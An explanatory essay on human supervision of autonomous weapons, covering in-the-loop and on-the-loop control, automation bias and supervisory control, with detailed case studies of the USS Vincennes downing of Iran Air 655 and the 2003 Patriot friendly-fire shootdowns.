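# Human supervision of autonomous weapons, and why it weakens under speed and complexity

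## The three modes of control and what the human is there to do

An autonomous weapon can, once someone has activated it, select and attack a target without any further action by a person. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles approaching a ship, comes close to this. The US Navy first installed it in 1980, and many navies still use it. Armed forces that own such weapons generally promise that people will keep supervising them. This supervision varies a great deal, and it is usually classified by where the person stands in relation to a "loop", the repeating cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts.

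| Mode | What it means | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The weapon cannot attack a target until a person approves that attack | No attack |
| Human on the loop | The weapon selects and attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it | The attack goes ahead |
| Human out of the loop (fully autonomous) | After activation the weapon selects and attacks, and no person can approve or stop the attack | The attack goes ahead |

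The term "loop" comes from control engineering. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the phrase to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. A middle position came later, and in 2009 a US Air Force plan forecast that people would increasingly be "on" the loop, monitoring decisions instead of making them. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic that argued for a ban, then defined the three modes together in wording that is still used. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer with no interest in a ban campaign, takes his definitions from it.

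The campaigners counted an "on the loop" weapon as fully autonomous if the human supervision was too limited to matter, for example because the person had no time to override the computer or had to watch dozens of aircraft at once. So from the start, a weapon could be labelled "on the loop" without being meaningfully supervised.

The United States uses other words. The Pentagon's first directive on the subject came out two days after *Losing Humanity*, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted. The current edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack by itself after activation. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are a subset of the autonomous ones, and they give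 the operator a means to step in and end an attack. (Human Rights Watch (2023) spotted that the new edition drops the word "human" before "operator", though the glossary still defines an operator as a person.)

The two vocabularies overlap but don't match exactly. A missile that finds its target after launch can count as semi-autonomous if a person chose the target, even when nobody can call the missile back. The definition of "operator-supervised" requires only that the operator be able to end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is a weaker requirement than being able to stop the first wrong shot.

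### One attack, step by step

Suppose someone fires a rocket at a military base defended by a C-RAM, the land version of the Phalanx. Its radar has to find an object in the air, and software has to identify it as a rocket and not a helicopter, for instance by its speed and path. The remaining steps are to select it as the target from everything on the radar, decide to attack, fire, and assess whether the rocket is gone or needs another burst. According to the Navy fact sheet that Human Rights Watch quotes, the Phalanx can carry out the whole sequence alone.

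A person can enter at any of these points. Someone who must press a button before the gun fires is in the loop, at the decision. Someone who can only cancel is on the loop, between decision and release. Both usually take the earlier steps on trust. If the software has labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile, the operator sees the same symbol on the screen as for a correct identification. The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to automate nearly everything around the human's choice of targets: acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, bringing them to the operator's attention, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and steering the munition at the end. The human still selects the targets, but the information used to select them may come entirely from the machine.

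Weapons that do much the same work can therefore sit in different modes. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts short-range rockets, recommends a response, and an operator must give the command to fire almost at once, so a person is in the loop. Published accounts of the C-RAM conflict. A US Army publication described an operator who certifies the target, which would also put a person in the loop. P. W. Singer, who writes on military robotics, described an operator with half a second to veto, which would put the person on the loop. The operator of the German Mantis, a gun system for defending bases, "only has to monitor" the engagement, and Human Rights Watch could not establish whether monitoring included any power to override, without which the operator could only watch.

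A single weapon can also switch between modes. The Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, has semi-automatic and automatic settings, and the crew can change between them during a battle. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), an Army Research Laboratory primer for air-defence commanders, describes the switch to automatic as "trading control", meaning that the computer takes over the operator's work until the operator takes it back. South Korea installed the SGR-1 sentry gun for testing along its border with the North in 2010. The gun needed a human command to fire, but an engineering magazine had reported that it also had an automatic mode. The roboticist Noel Sharkey told Human Rights Watch that the South Korean government had at first made similar statements and later removed them from its websites.

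A lost radio link can change the mode of control without anyone choosing to change it. A drone that waits for human approval still has to do something when that approval can no longer reach it. The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's directive prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle from selecting and attacking new targets by itself when communications fail.

DiNapoli concludes from such difficulties that the military should stop describing control in terms of a loop altogether. His example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. The same driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping the distance. He adds that the phrase "in the loop" sets no minimum for the quality of the person's involvement. Both complaints are fair, and they seriously weaken "there will always be a human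 in the loop" as a political assurance. They weaken the terms themselves less, provided that whoever uses them specifies the step and the moment. A mode describes who controls one step of one attack at one time, so it should not be read as a property of the weapon.

### The supervisor's job

The person on the loop does what engineers call supervisory control: setting goals for an automatic system, monitoring it and intervening when needed, instead of operating it directly. Thomas Sheridan developed the idea for space flight, where signals take minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so ground controllers cannot steer it in real time. He proposed dividing control between people on the ground and a computer on board. In *Supervisory Control Systems*, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) found jobs of this kind in nuclear and chemical plants, aircraft, ships and urban transit.

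Sheridan gave the supervisor five functions, which Hawley and colleagues apply to air defence. The supervisor plans, teaches the computer what to do, monitors it, intervenes, and learns from the result. For a missile battery, planning and teaching would include deciding where to site the launchers and which radar tracks the computer should treat as hostile. Much of the human's influence on an attack may come from these decisions, made hours before anything appears on the screen. Hawley and colleagues also insist that nobody really chose this arrangement, because the operator became a supervisor once computers took over the moment-to-moment work.

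A chemical plant supervisor has the fairly clear purpose of keeping the process where it should be. People who ask for human supervision of weapons have at least three different purposes in mind.

One of the human's jobs is to catch the machine's errors, such as an airliner misclassified as a bomber or radar noise misclassified as a missile.

The human is also there to make the judgements that the law of war requires. Distinction means that attackers may target only fighters and military objects, never civilians who take no part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions require the attacker to do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it proves unlawful. In 2012 Human Rights Watch argued that only a person could apply such rules, because telling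 a frightened civilian from a threatening enemy requires reading intentions. That was an untested prediction about technology, and predictions about what computers will never do have often been wrong. There is still a case for a human without it, because the rules bind the people who plan and decide on attacks, and someone has to weigh military gain against civilian lives, a balance that no sensor measures.

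The last purpose is accountability. Human Rights Watch argued that keeping people in the decision to attack makes it easier to find someone to hold responsible, and so to deter crimes.

These three purposes require different things. To catch errors, a supervisor needs evidence that does not come from the machine. To make the legal judgement, they need to know the place, the people in it and the purpose of the attack. To answer for the attack, at least on paper, they only have to be present and named in the log, so an army can give that job to someone who has no means of doing the other two.

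### Why people are bad at watching machines

People often use "human error" to describe several distinct failures. Automation bias is the tendency, when making a decision, to accept a machine's output without checking it or to miss what the machine did not flag. Complacency is unwarranted trust that builds up beforehand, while the system works well, so that the supervisor stops making sensible checks. Another failure is the loss of situation awareness. Hawley and colleagues use Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which is perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. People who have not been handling a process tend to lose all three abilities, and they are slower to notice that something is wrong and to act on it.

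The classic account of the operator's role is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, which usually means watching for rare breakdowns and taking over when they happen. Bainbridge argues that this arrangement erodes the abilities it depends on. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when an emergency comes. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators need time to build a picture of the plant's current state. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this, but someone who must act at once doesn't have that time.

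Monitoring fails for different reasons. Citing laboratory work on vigilance, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Requiring a written log does not help, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. And if engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this monitoring task impossible. The most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a human, may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

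Bainbridge ran no new experiment, and industrial plants differ from battlefields. Hawley and colleagues applied the argument to air defence but conceded that many conclusions in the field are rules of thumb. One important difference between the settings is the consequence of stopping. Bainbridge allows that a process should be shut down automatically where stopping it is simple and cheap. The equivalent for a weapon is to hold fire. This often does little harm when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, but when a missile is approaching a ship, a supervisor who hesitates over a correct warning may lose the crew.

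The best argument for leaving the human on the loop is that waiting for approval can lead to more deaths. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief makes this argument about Ukraine, whose Octopus drone intercepts Russian drones without needing approval for each interception. It argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths, than letting the system fire under rules set in advance. That seems right for drones and missiles in open sky, but the argument is weaker when the system might shoot at something with people in it.

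Speed and load also explain why supervision can look sound for years and then collapse. Brittle control works at the tempo and load it was designed for and fails abruptly beyond them. Suppose a supervisor needs 20 seconds to check a target properly. The supervisor has time to spare at one target a minute and none at three. At six a minute, the supervisor must skip half the targets or give each one half the time it needs, even though the equipment and procedure haven't changed and a person is still in the loop. The Cipher Brief reports that Avengers, a Ukrainian system that searches drone and camera footage, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about 70 an hour, day and night. Humans still validate the targets, but how well they do it depends on how many of them share the work, which the article does not give.

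### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose classifying human involvement by its causal role rather than by whether the human is "in" or "on" the loop. Involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without it, and corrective if the process produces a decision anyway and the human can only prevent or change it. They compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. Their main concern is civilian AI under European law, but their distinction also sharpens the older one from the weapons debate, as they intended.

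Sheridan's older scale ranked automation on ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six it gives the operator a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. Baum and Laux see this single step on the scale as a change of kind, because the operator's silence now has the opposite effect. If the operator is distracted, confused or cut off, a weapon that needs approval will not fire, but one that fires unless vetoed will.

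But requiring a person's approval guarantees very little about the quality of the decision. Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as "in the loop" however routine it has become, but they also say that a person who clicks "approve" without judging anything provides no oversight. Rubber-stamping, which is approval given as a formality without an examination that could have led to refusal, therefore passes their causal test but fails their test of oversight. They think a well-prepared person who can intervene may protect people better than a bored one whose approval is required.

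Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* draws the line in a similar place. Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns on these weapons. He grades human control in five levels. At the top level, a person with full awareness of the target area deliberates about the attack. At the second, the person weighs several targets that the computer suggests, which Sharkey would accept if there is enough time to deliberate. He rejects the third, where the person approves a computer's recommendation, the fourth, where the person has only a short time to veto an attack, and the fifth, full autonomy. The top three levels all count as "in the loop", including the one he rejects. Probably few attacks with ordinary long-range weapons fully meet his ideal, so it is more useful as a list of what to look for than as a minimum standard.

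To supervise a weapon, a human needs the time, information, competence and authority to say no to an attack. If any one of these is missing, the role is nominal, so all four should be checked when an attack goes wrong.

Time means the veto window, which runs from the moment a supervisor can know of a coming attack to the last moment when anyone can stop it. If the radar detects something before the operator learns of it, the window starts when the operator learns of it. Singer's half second may be enough time to press a button, but it is certainly too short to question whether the screen is right.

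Operators need information that is at least partly independent of the system they supervise. An operator who knows the target only through the computer's classification has no basis for refusing except a hunch. Baum and Laux also worry that long use of a system can teach people to see danger the way the system does, so that it partly shapes even their second thoughts.

Bainbridge writes about competence, which includes knowing the particular ways this system goes wrong. A crew is unlikely to learn these from watching the system succeed.

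Authority includes both the formal right to refuse and a control that makes the refusal effective. It also depends on whether operators feel able to refuse. Singer observed that few C-RAM operators were willing to challenge a machine whose judgement they thought was better than their own. A commander who punishes hesitation more readily than error can also take away the operator's veto without changing the rules.

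## The downing of Iran Air 655 by USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled trip from Bandar Abbas, on Iran's southern coast, to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14, an American-made fighter that Iran had bought before its revolution.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, the most advanced system of its kind in any navy, which links a long-range radar to computers, screens and anti-aircraft missiles. A human was still in the loop, since the missiles launched only after the captain, William Rogers, decided to fire and turned a key. Conditions were also better than supervisors often get. Rogers had one approaching aircraft to judge and full authority not to fire. His crew had trained on Aegis for a year, including in simulated combat, though they had never faced the pressure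 of a real battle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*.

The main source is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), better known as the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. His team could compare what the crew remembered with the ship's data tapes, which recorded second by second the data Aegis held on every aircraft.

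### Seven minutes

Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and US commanders had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. US captains also remembered the frigate Stark, which an Iraqi aircraft had attacked by mistake in 1987. After that attack, the US government made clear that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing.

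That morning Iranian gunboats fired near the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser went after them with the frigate Elmer Montgomery and opened fire at 9:43, ship's time. The Airbus took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, from an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force.

| Ship's time | What Aegis recorded (nautical miles, feet) | What happened in the control room |
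|---|---|---|
| 9:47 | Aircraft appears 47 miles away | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 9:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, climbing | Radio warnings are under way; an operator reports an F-14; a gun jams |
| 9:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, climbing | Rogers tells headquarters he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 9:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, climbing | Rogers holds fire; the warnings continue |
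| 9:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, climbing | Reports of falling altitude begin late in this minute |
| 9:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, climbing | Two missiles leave the ship |

The F-14 label began with a stray transponder signal. Aircraft transponders answer a radio query with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, while any aircraft can use Mode III. Flight 655 sent the same Mode III code throughout its flight. But an operator on the Vincennes, querying it through a device separate from the main Aegis system, received a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The device listened for replies from a set distance, which the operator had to adjust by hand as the aircraft approached, but he left it on the airport for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thought that a military aircraft parked there had probably answered, because radio signals were traveling unusually far that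 day. Aegis never received a Mode II code from the airliner, but by then the report had spread through the room, and someone had typed "F-14" beside the aircraft on a large screen.

A sailor looked for the flight in the airline timetable but missed it. Cox (2018), who directs the Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* that this was partly because the room was dark, the time zones were confusing and the flight was late.

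The ship then warned the aircraft repeatedly by radio and got no reply. Rogers took the silence as a sign that the aircraft was hostile, but it was weak evidence. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and with air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency. Even if he was listening, the messages didn't make clear which aircraft they were for. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, the Navy later told the international civil aviation body that only one warning had been unmistakable. Another ship sent that warning 40 seconds before the launch.

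Meanwhile the gunfight went on. The cruiser turned hard at 30 knots to bring a working gun to bear after the jam, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks. Rogers kept his own display on the gunboats and relied on his air-defence adviser for news of the aircraft. The altitude reports he received were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer who tracked the air picture began reporting, and eventually shouting, that it was descending. Rogers gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of those reports.

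Fogarty estimated that about three minutes and 40 seconds passed between Rogers learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who headed the US command for the region, thought Rogers made the real decision in less than a minute, as the aircraft approached a range of ten miles.

### What the crew could see

Rogers and his senior officers sat in front of four large screens that showed each aircraft's position, heading and any label the crew had attached. The screens could not show altitude in real time. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, an officer had to select it and compare successive figures on a small display at his own console. Rogers did not normally use his display, because he thought his operators were better at it. His adviser had one directly in front of him but did not check it, and told the investigators that he "had no reason to doubt" the people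 reporting to him.

Since the tapes showed a steady climb, Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why anyone had reported a descent. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect a particular event unconsciously distort the evidence to fit it. The warnings had prepared the crew for an attack, and the Mode II signal then convinced several of them that they were watching one. After that, even trivial things looked suspicious, such as the aircraft flying three or four miles off the centre line of a 20-mile-wide air corridor. The petty officer then reported a dive like one an attacker might have made. He also thought the officer running the ship's air-defence desk was weak and inexperienced, so he took the lead himself, and the others accepted what he told them.

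This is close to the reverse of automation bias, because the crew believed one another over a machine that had the altitude right.

The specialists' diagnosis is plausible but hard to test, and they made it after the hearings. Fogarty also offered more ordinary possible explanations. The petty officer might have misread his display and swapped range for altitude, or he might have called out only the falling range, which others took for altitude. The crew's memories can't establish which explanation is right. Several people recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet around the time of the launch, but the tapes show the airliner passing through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell toward the sea.

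Cox gives the computers a larger part in the error. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from another ship, and the system reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet landing on a distant carrier. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474 and was correctly told that it was "descending", but the number now referred to the Navy jet. Fogarty's timeline is consistent with this in one respect, since it records that an operator briefly called up 4474 at 9:52, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away. But Fogarty also concluded that the ships had not mixed up track numbers, and in his account the petty officer reported a descent several times while following the right aircraft. Cox's version is possible, but he states it with more confidence than the published record supports. Reuben Pitts, who led the tape analysis, was still giving talks two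 decades later to correct what he considered myths about the case, according to Johns Hopkins APL (2009).

### The view from the Sides

The frigate Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and exchanged data with it by radio link, so its captain, David Carlson, saw much the same information. He had his crew point a missile-guidance radar at the aircraft, since Iranian military pilots usually turned for home when they detected one, but this aircraft kept going. Carlson judged that it was not a threat because it was slow, climbing and giving off no radar signals, and because no F-14 was known to have attacked a ship.

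Cox writes that Carlson had recognised the plane as an airliner, but Carlson told the U.S. Naval Institute that he still thought it was an F-14, though not one that was attacking. His technicians worked out from the transponder code that it was a commercial flight, but he learned this only after Vincennes had fired its missiles.

Then Carlson heard Rogers announce over the radio that he meant to shoot. Carlson went through his own reasons again and began to doubt them, because Rogers had an Aegis cruiser and an intelligence team and "must know something I don't know". He said nothing, and later accepted some of the blame for that. His silence looks more like automation bias than anything that happened on the Vincennes, since he gave up a correct judgement partly because he trusted the other ship's more advanced system.

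Carlson's assessment aboard the Sides is good evidence that a competent officer could reach the right conclusion from the available data. It is weaker evidence that Rogers should have done so, because Carlson was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying towards his ship.

### Does the case favour more automation?

The obvious argument for automation is that the Aegis data were correct and frightened people got them wrong. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on those data, he might not have fired. A computer does not mishear a colleague or get thrown about by a sharp turn. Better training alone may not fix the problem, because this crew had trained for much the same situation.

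But correct data about the aircraft did not establish what it was. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US officer, pointed out in his review of the report that nobody had claimed Aegis could identify a type of aircraft. The transponder could not do so either. The Los Angeles Times' *Beyond Visual Range* explained that such a system can at best confirm a friend, and cannot tell a neutral from an enemy. Iranian military aircraft had used civilian codes and sometimes followed civilian routes, so even a perfect reading of the Aegis data would have left some doubt.

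An automatic system would also have needed a rule for handling that doubt, and people with the same fears would have written it. Rogers had said he intended to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft did not turn away. A computer applying this rule would have shot down the airliner about a minute and a half earlier than he did. Rogers waited, against his adviser's request, because the ship had picked up none of the radar signals he expected from an F-14. A rule against firing on climbing aircraft would have saved Flight 655, but Crowe noted that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked the ship.

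The reviewing officers disagreed about whether the false reports of a descent changed the outcome. Crist thought the last one may have been pivotal, in which case a computer that flagged the contradiction between the shouted reports and the radar might have stopped the attack. Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the matter, given how little time was left and how much else remained uncertain, which would mean Rogers would probably have fired on accurate information too. The case is better evidence for having machines check what people claim than for the much larger step of handing the decision to Aegis, which neither view supports.

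### Does it count against relying on approval?

The rival lesson is that the displays and the pace of events helped produce the error, so requiring a human to decide is a poor safeguard by itself. Both admirals accepted part of this. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large screens and making the transponder device follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe, after visiting a mock-up of the control room, wanted a way to separate crucial information from the rest. Fogarty also observed that naval weapons could hit a target farther away, and often sooner, than sensors could evaluate it. In the confined waters of the Gulf, this meant a captain had a missile ready to fire before he had good grounds for firing it.

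Bad displays were only part of the explanation. The adviser could have seen the correct altitude by glancing at his console. Rogers had also reorganised his team so that the adviser handled air defence for both the ship and the wider force while talking to headquarters on the radio. Fogarty noted that this arrangement left the adviser less able to assess the aircraft himself.

Rogers was also partly responsible for the pace. Cox writes that Rogers took the Vincennes 50 miles from its assigned station before the destroyer squadron's commander countermanded the move, and that when the helicopter came under fire, he turned back and followed the gunboats into Iranian waters. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the ship's data show the boats turning towards the cruiser at 9:42, a minute after Rogers had received permission to shoot at them. Carlson thought the whole pursuit was a mistake. If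 these critics are right, a fight that Rogers could have avoided took up much of his attention and contributed to the deaths of the passengers on Flight 655.

Even a second approval looks like a weak safeguard here. Rogers told Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from a ship in Bahrain, that he intended to fire on an F-14, and Less agreed, provided that the Vincennes warned the aircraft first. But Less had no live data to check the claim against. The adviser, the captain and the admiral all relied on the same mistaken identification, so each additional approval came from a more senior officer but added very little evidence.

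### The aftermath

The first official account repeated the crew's mistake. Crowe told the public that the aircraft had been travelling at more than 500 miles an hour, diving, and outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared each claim with Fogarty's findings. Crowe also said that the Vincennes had been in international waters, and later admitted that this was wrong. Some critics wrongly blamed the equipment instead. *The System That Brought Down Flight 655* (Harper's, 1988) carried a commentary claiming that Aegis had miscalculated the altitude, which the tapes disproved.

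Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no discipline, so nobody faced a court-martial. But Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser for failing to check what he told Captain Rogers. Crowe objected that the adviser's conduct was not culpable and that a letter meant to be private could not remain so amid the publicity. The Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, for starting the surface fight and letting an airliner fly into it. The White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988) attributed the deaths to the war between Iran and Iraq. Rogers received the Legion of Merit, a senior military decoration, at the end of his tour.

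President Reagan sent Iran a note of deep regret but no formal apology, according to doc.surf's *Iran Air Flight 655*, and in 1996 the two governments settled the case at the International Court of Justice.

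## The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot missile system trusted their computers when they wrongly labelled friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. This was roughly the opposite of the mistake made by the crew of the Vincennes, who misjudged an aircraft that their computers were tracking correctly. Within eleven days, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

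The Patriot did well against the missiles it was deployed to stop. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriots had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and had stopped at least eight. But US batteries fired at only eleven targets in the whole campaign, and nearly one in five of those was a friendly aircraft.

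### How a battery decides

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station. Riggs (2004) describes the station in *Blue On Blue*, based on his time with one battery as an embedded television reporter. Two soldiers sit side by side at radar screens. One uses a joystick to select an object and start identifying it, and the officer next to him decides what to do about it. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

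By the time a symbol appears on the screen, the computer has done most of the identifying. It compares the object's flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria and checks for a friendly reply from the object's transponder, a system called IFF ("identification friend or foe"). Two of the possible labels that matter here are "ballistic missile" and "anti-radiation missile". A ballistic missile, such as the Scud, falls on its target along an arc. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar signals, so a crew that sees one approaching has reason to think it is aimed at them.

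The operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, where the battery fires unless someone stops it. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist, began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that a contractor's engineer told him the company had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Automating Safeguard was reasonable because there was little at that altitude to confuse with a warhead and the alternative was a nuclear strike. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft. Its automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, so operators had few chances to influence an engagement under way.

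The Army at first told units not to use the Patriot's automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Scuds came too fast for operators to handle each step themselves. The number of Scuds the Patriot hit is disputed, but the Army left the war confident in the system, and automatic mode became normal practice.

### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The pilot had just begun his descent, at about 18,000 feet, when the missile hit. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the fullest account and summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry. The Board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from witnesses in both forces.

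The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The battery queried the object's transponder and got no reply. The object now met all the criteria for a hostile missile, so the crew fired. The rules of engagement allowed this as self-defence, and DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators reached the same conclusion.

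The Board traced the false label to the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which were broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide rather than only those Iraq was known to have. An encrypted reply from the aircraft's transponder would have prevented the mistake, but the transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it.

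Part of the reason may be that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought a fuller picture of the air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The battery's operating mode is harder to establish. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it was in "autonomous mode", and the Board lists autonomous operation among the causes. But the Board uses the word to mean that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the computer could fire by itself. The Board also describes a crew who had to decide whether to engage, which suggests that someone approved the shot. Hawley, by contrast, treats both shootdowns as consequences of using automatic mode. The published accounts do not establish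 whether a soldier approved this attack or only failed to stop it.

The two accounts also conflict over how long the crew had. The Board puts it at about one minute, while Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. Hawley mentions his figure in passing and doesn't say what it measures. He may be counting from a later moment, such as when the label appeared. The Board investigated this one event in detail, so its figure probably deserves more weight.

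If the crew did have a minute, lack of time does not fully explain why they fired. The Board thought that if they had held fire, the computer would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's path changed. But the Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". A press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database (2004) called the crew inexperienced, whereas the Board called them fully trained. Both could be true, since the training had focused on generic threats and taught crews little about spotting false alarms.

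### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to the Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* says the battery was preparing to shoot. The Defense Science Board's summary says only that the pilot's side mistook the battery for an enemy missile system.

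There is little good evidence about the Patriot crew. *Air Defense* (2003), on the military news site StrategyPage, claimed that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. This is a weak source for an important claim, and it gives no times for the crew's decisions. If the claim is correct, the battery went from "on the loop" to "out of the loop" simply because the crew had left the truck.

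Pilots had already become wary of the Patriot. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth on crews who tried to prevent mistaken attacks by releasing chaff to confuse the radar, manoeuvring hard and making frantic radio calls to get a battery to break its lock.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any missile was fired. They left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. This restored a kind of human approval, but the command that approved firing was also the ordinary command to prepare a launcher.

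Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was over central Iraq, returning from a bombing raid, when a ballistic missile track appeared on Patriot screens. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to be prepared, but they were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired.

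Central Command's account differs from Hawley's. According to its summary of the investigation, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Riggs's unnamed Army sources support Hawley on the wording of the order. The official summary may have described the order by its effect, but the difference matters because in Central Command's account a human approved an attack on a target he believed was real, while in Hawley's he approved it without knowing that he had.

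According to Riggs's sources, the symbol that Echo Battery's crew saw looked more convincing than earlier false tracks. Several batteries appeared to be following the same missile, and the computer showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's position. A soldier could press a tab to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriot missiles had launched before anyone checked. The accounts agree that the crew had a matter of seconds, but no published figure gives the exact time.

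Central Command found that matching reports from two batteries and the command centre had made everyone "increasingly confident". Those reports should have added less confidence than they did. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars, and if several radars helped produce the error, their agreement is poor evidence that the track was real.

Accounts also differ on what the computer had detected. According to the official summary, operators mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley says there was no missile and the track was false, and that the interceptor, which has its own seeker for the last part of the flight, searched for a missile and found the F/A-18. Checking the speed would probably have exposed a mislabelled aircraft, but it might not have exposed a false track, because the computer could have calculated a missile's speed for something that wasn't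 there. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so the dispute may never be settled.

There had been warnings. A Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but an internal Army report quoted by Riggs said nobody had told the units in Kuwait. Riggs saw a contractor burst into a command post there, shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly fired at a Navy F/A-18.

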